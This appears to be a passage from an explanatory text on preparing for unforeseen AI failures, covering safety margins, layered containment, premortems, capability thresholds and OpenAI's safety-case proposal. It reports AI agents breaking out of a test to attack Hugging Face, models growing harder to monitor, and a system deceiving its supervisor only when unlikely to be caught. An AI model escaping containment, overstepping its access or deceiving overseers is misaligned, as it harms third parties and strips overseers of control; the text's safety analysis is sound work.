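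The paper's imaginary self-driving cars show why a more predictable system can be better than a more capable one. Suppose one car arrives safely on 95% of journeys in clear weather but only 14% in fog. If 60% of days are clear, it succeeds about 62.5% of the time overall. A second car succeeds on 80% of journeys, but nobody can tell which ones will fail. A passenger who takes the first car on clear days and the train on foggy ones will have 3% of journeys fail, compared with 20% in the second car.

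With the first car, she takes the train on 40% of days to avoid failures on an extra 17% of days. That car is the better choice if a failure is more than 0.40/0.17, or about 2.4, times as bad as the inconvenience of the train, as a crash certainly is. For a film recommendation, where a failure does almost no harm, the more capable system would usually be better. Predictability alone is a poor goal, because a car that always crashes is perfectly predictable. The paper therefore recommends balancing validity and predictability.

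The predictor can be a person, the system itself or a separate program. It can forecast before the system runs, or check the output before anyone uses it. Checking the output is easier, but it is too late if an agent has already deleted a file. All these predictors share the rule of three's weakness because they learn from past cases. A predictor that has seen fog but never snow may wrongly put snowy days inside the envelope.

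### Margins, premortems and thresholds

Some precautions work without predicting how a failure will happen. An engineer who expects a bridge to carry 20 tonnes may build it to hold 40. She doesn't need to know whether the extra load will come from a traffic jam, an overweight lorry or a mistake in her own calculations. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is to give it less access than seems safe.

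Several layers of protection can also provide a margin of safety. If three layers each stop 90% of escape attempts, and their failures are independent, only one attempt in 1,000 gets through. But if a shared weakness makes all three fail on the same attempts, one in ten gets through. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company combines restricted sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers with monitoring. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. These tests are useful mainly because they may find a weakness that the layers share.

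In a premortem, people about to carry out a plan assume that it has already failed, and each writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the technique in 2007. Imagining the failure in hindsight makes it easier to think of causes. In a 1989 experiment, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain than as possible.

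That is modest evidence for premortems, because a longer list of reasons isn't necessarily more accurate. Fischhoff's experiments also suggest that imagining an outcome as fact may make it look more likely than it is. A premortem is therefore better for finding things to check than for estimating their probabilities.

With a threshold, a developer commits in advance to act when a measurement reaches a certain level. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, while one with Critical capability could create unprecedented new routes. The second definition is a prediction in kind, since nobody can list routes that don't exist yet. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce a High model's risks before releasing it, and must have safeguards for a Critical model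 even during development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes other developers' policies that likewise include conditions for halting development.

A threshold has to leave time to respond. Suppose an ability doubles every four months and the safeguards take six months to build. The ability will grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, during that time, so the developer must start when it is at about 35% of the dangerous level. If she tests only every four months, the ability could double again before she notices, so the threshold should be at about 18%.

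Thresholds work only for abilities someone has decided to measure. In 2025 OpenAI set them for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It put long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards in a separate group for further research, although both are relevant to the attack on Hugging Face a year later. The commitment also depends on OpenAI's leaders, who can reject the safeguards its safety advisers recommend, subject to oversight by a board committee.

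### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

On 28 September 2026, two months after it found that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed a procedure that combines several of these measures. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for behaviour that scores well.) Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them.

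Someone who writes a safety case has to do more than report that tests found no failures. She has to explain why the tests would have found a serious failure, and what would limit the harm if they missed one. She can do this for a broad class of failures, such as any attempt by an agent to reach the internet, without knowing how the agent would try.

According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the documents must cover how the company trains a model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A member of another team then writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently assessing the risk, and the training team must reply. This resembles a premortem, but the critic has less reason to want the plan to go ahead. Any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds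 to a high-priority alert in time, and a new discovery that undermines the safety case must trigger a plan to pause every affected run.

The automatic pause probably wouldn't have prevented the attack in July, because OpenAI's staff did respond to the alert on 27 June and decided to let the test continue. The rule about new discoveries looks more useful, because agents that are supposed to work alone but share a message board undermine an argument that relies on isolation. But ExploitGym was a test of finished and experimental models, not a training run, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside or outside the company.

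OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft will be difficult, because each new level of ability adds complexity. Aircraft builders can draw on a long record of how aircraft fail, but a safety case for a model more capable than any before it must rely on evidence from weaker models, so it has the same problem as other tests whose conditions differ from actual use. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and extended monitoring to most uses of its frontier models, inside and outside the company.

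### Can developers afford to prepare for everything?

Developers can imagine more failures than they could guard against one by one, but general precautions are expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. Stricter security rules also caused "significant costs and delays" to research. In September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

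A developer can prevent many kinds of failure with one precaution. An agent that can't reach the internet can't attack another company, whether the goal is to get the answers to a test, more computing power or something nobody has thought of. The developer can also put more effort into preventing harms that are severe and hard to reverse, and accept small ones that can be repaired later. OpenAI uses similar criteria to decide which abilities to track.

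One can judge a precaution by comparing its cost with the expected saving. If a break-in would cost $500 million, and monitoring cuts its yearly chance from 10% to 2%, monitoring is worth up to $40 million a year. The calculation needs only a probability for the class of events, not a forecast of the victim or the method. But that probability is often little better than a guess. If the yearly chance were 1% without monitoring and 0.2% with it, monitoring would be worth only $4 million a year.

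A company may also spend too little on preparation, even when it has the right probabilities, if other people bear much of the damage. Competition makes this worse. OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it decided to pause without knowing whether rivals had comparable standards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed shared standards under which every developer would have to prove its safeguards adequate before passing a set level of capability. Their proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce this.

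They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of a model's loss. A loss of 2.5 means a perplexity of about 12, so the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. A developer can forecast perplexity well before training, but loss is a poor guide to a model's particular abilities. A model could therefore cross a perplexity threshold with no dangerous ability, or acquire one before crossing it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

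### Will gradual progress give enough warning?

The computer scientist Andrew Ng thinks developers will have plenty of time to prepare. In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, he describes a game of hide-and-seek in which his five-year-old daughter told her three-year-old brother to send Ng to the wrong room. She whispered so loudly that Ng heard the whole plan, and the boy's acting was terrible. Ng expects AI systems to learn to deceive just as gradually, so people will notice clumsy attempts long before the systems become skilful.

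Ng relies on Schaeffer et al.'s finding that many sudden jumps in test scores disappear when researchers give partial credit. He also points out that AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol surprised the public after many years of gradual progress in computer Go. His confidence depends on developers continuing to attack their own systems and monitor them as they improve.

The objection has some force, since before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had the kind of warning that Ng predicted. But OpenAI let the tests continue. Gradual progress gives people a chance to act only if somebody is watching the right measure and has the authority to stop the work.

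Progress can also be perfectly smooth and still invisible in tests. Suppose a harmful behaviour becomes ten times as common with each new model:

| Failure rate per use | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 tests | Expected cases in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 100 |

If the behaviour is common enough for the tests to have even a 10% chance of catching it, it will happen about 100 times in use, so customers will encounter it before the tests catch it. The method of Jones and colleagues could help because it can detect rising elicitation probabilities while the model still passes every ordinary test, but it works only for a behaviour that the developer has thought to look for.

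Deception is an especially hard case for Ng's argument. He caught his children because they were bad at it, and as they improve he will catch a smaller share of their attempts. In Steinhardt's example, the system doesn't deceive its supervisor until it is very likely to escape notice, so there may be no clumsy attempts to observe. A developer could still measure the underlying skill by asking the system to deceive in a controlled test, if the system does its best when asked. OpenAI reports that its models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable, and proposes requiring developers to show they can still monitor a model before it passes the first capability threshold.
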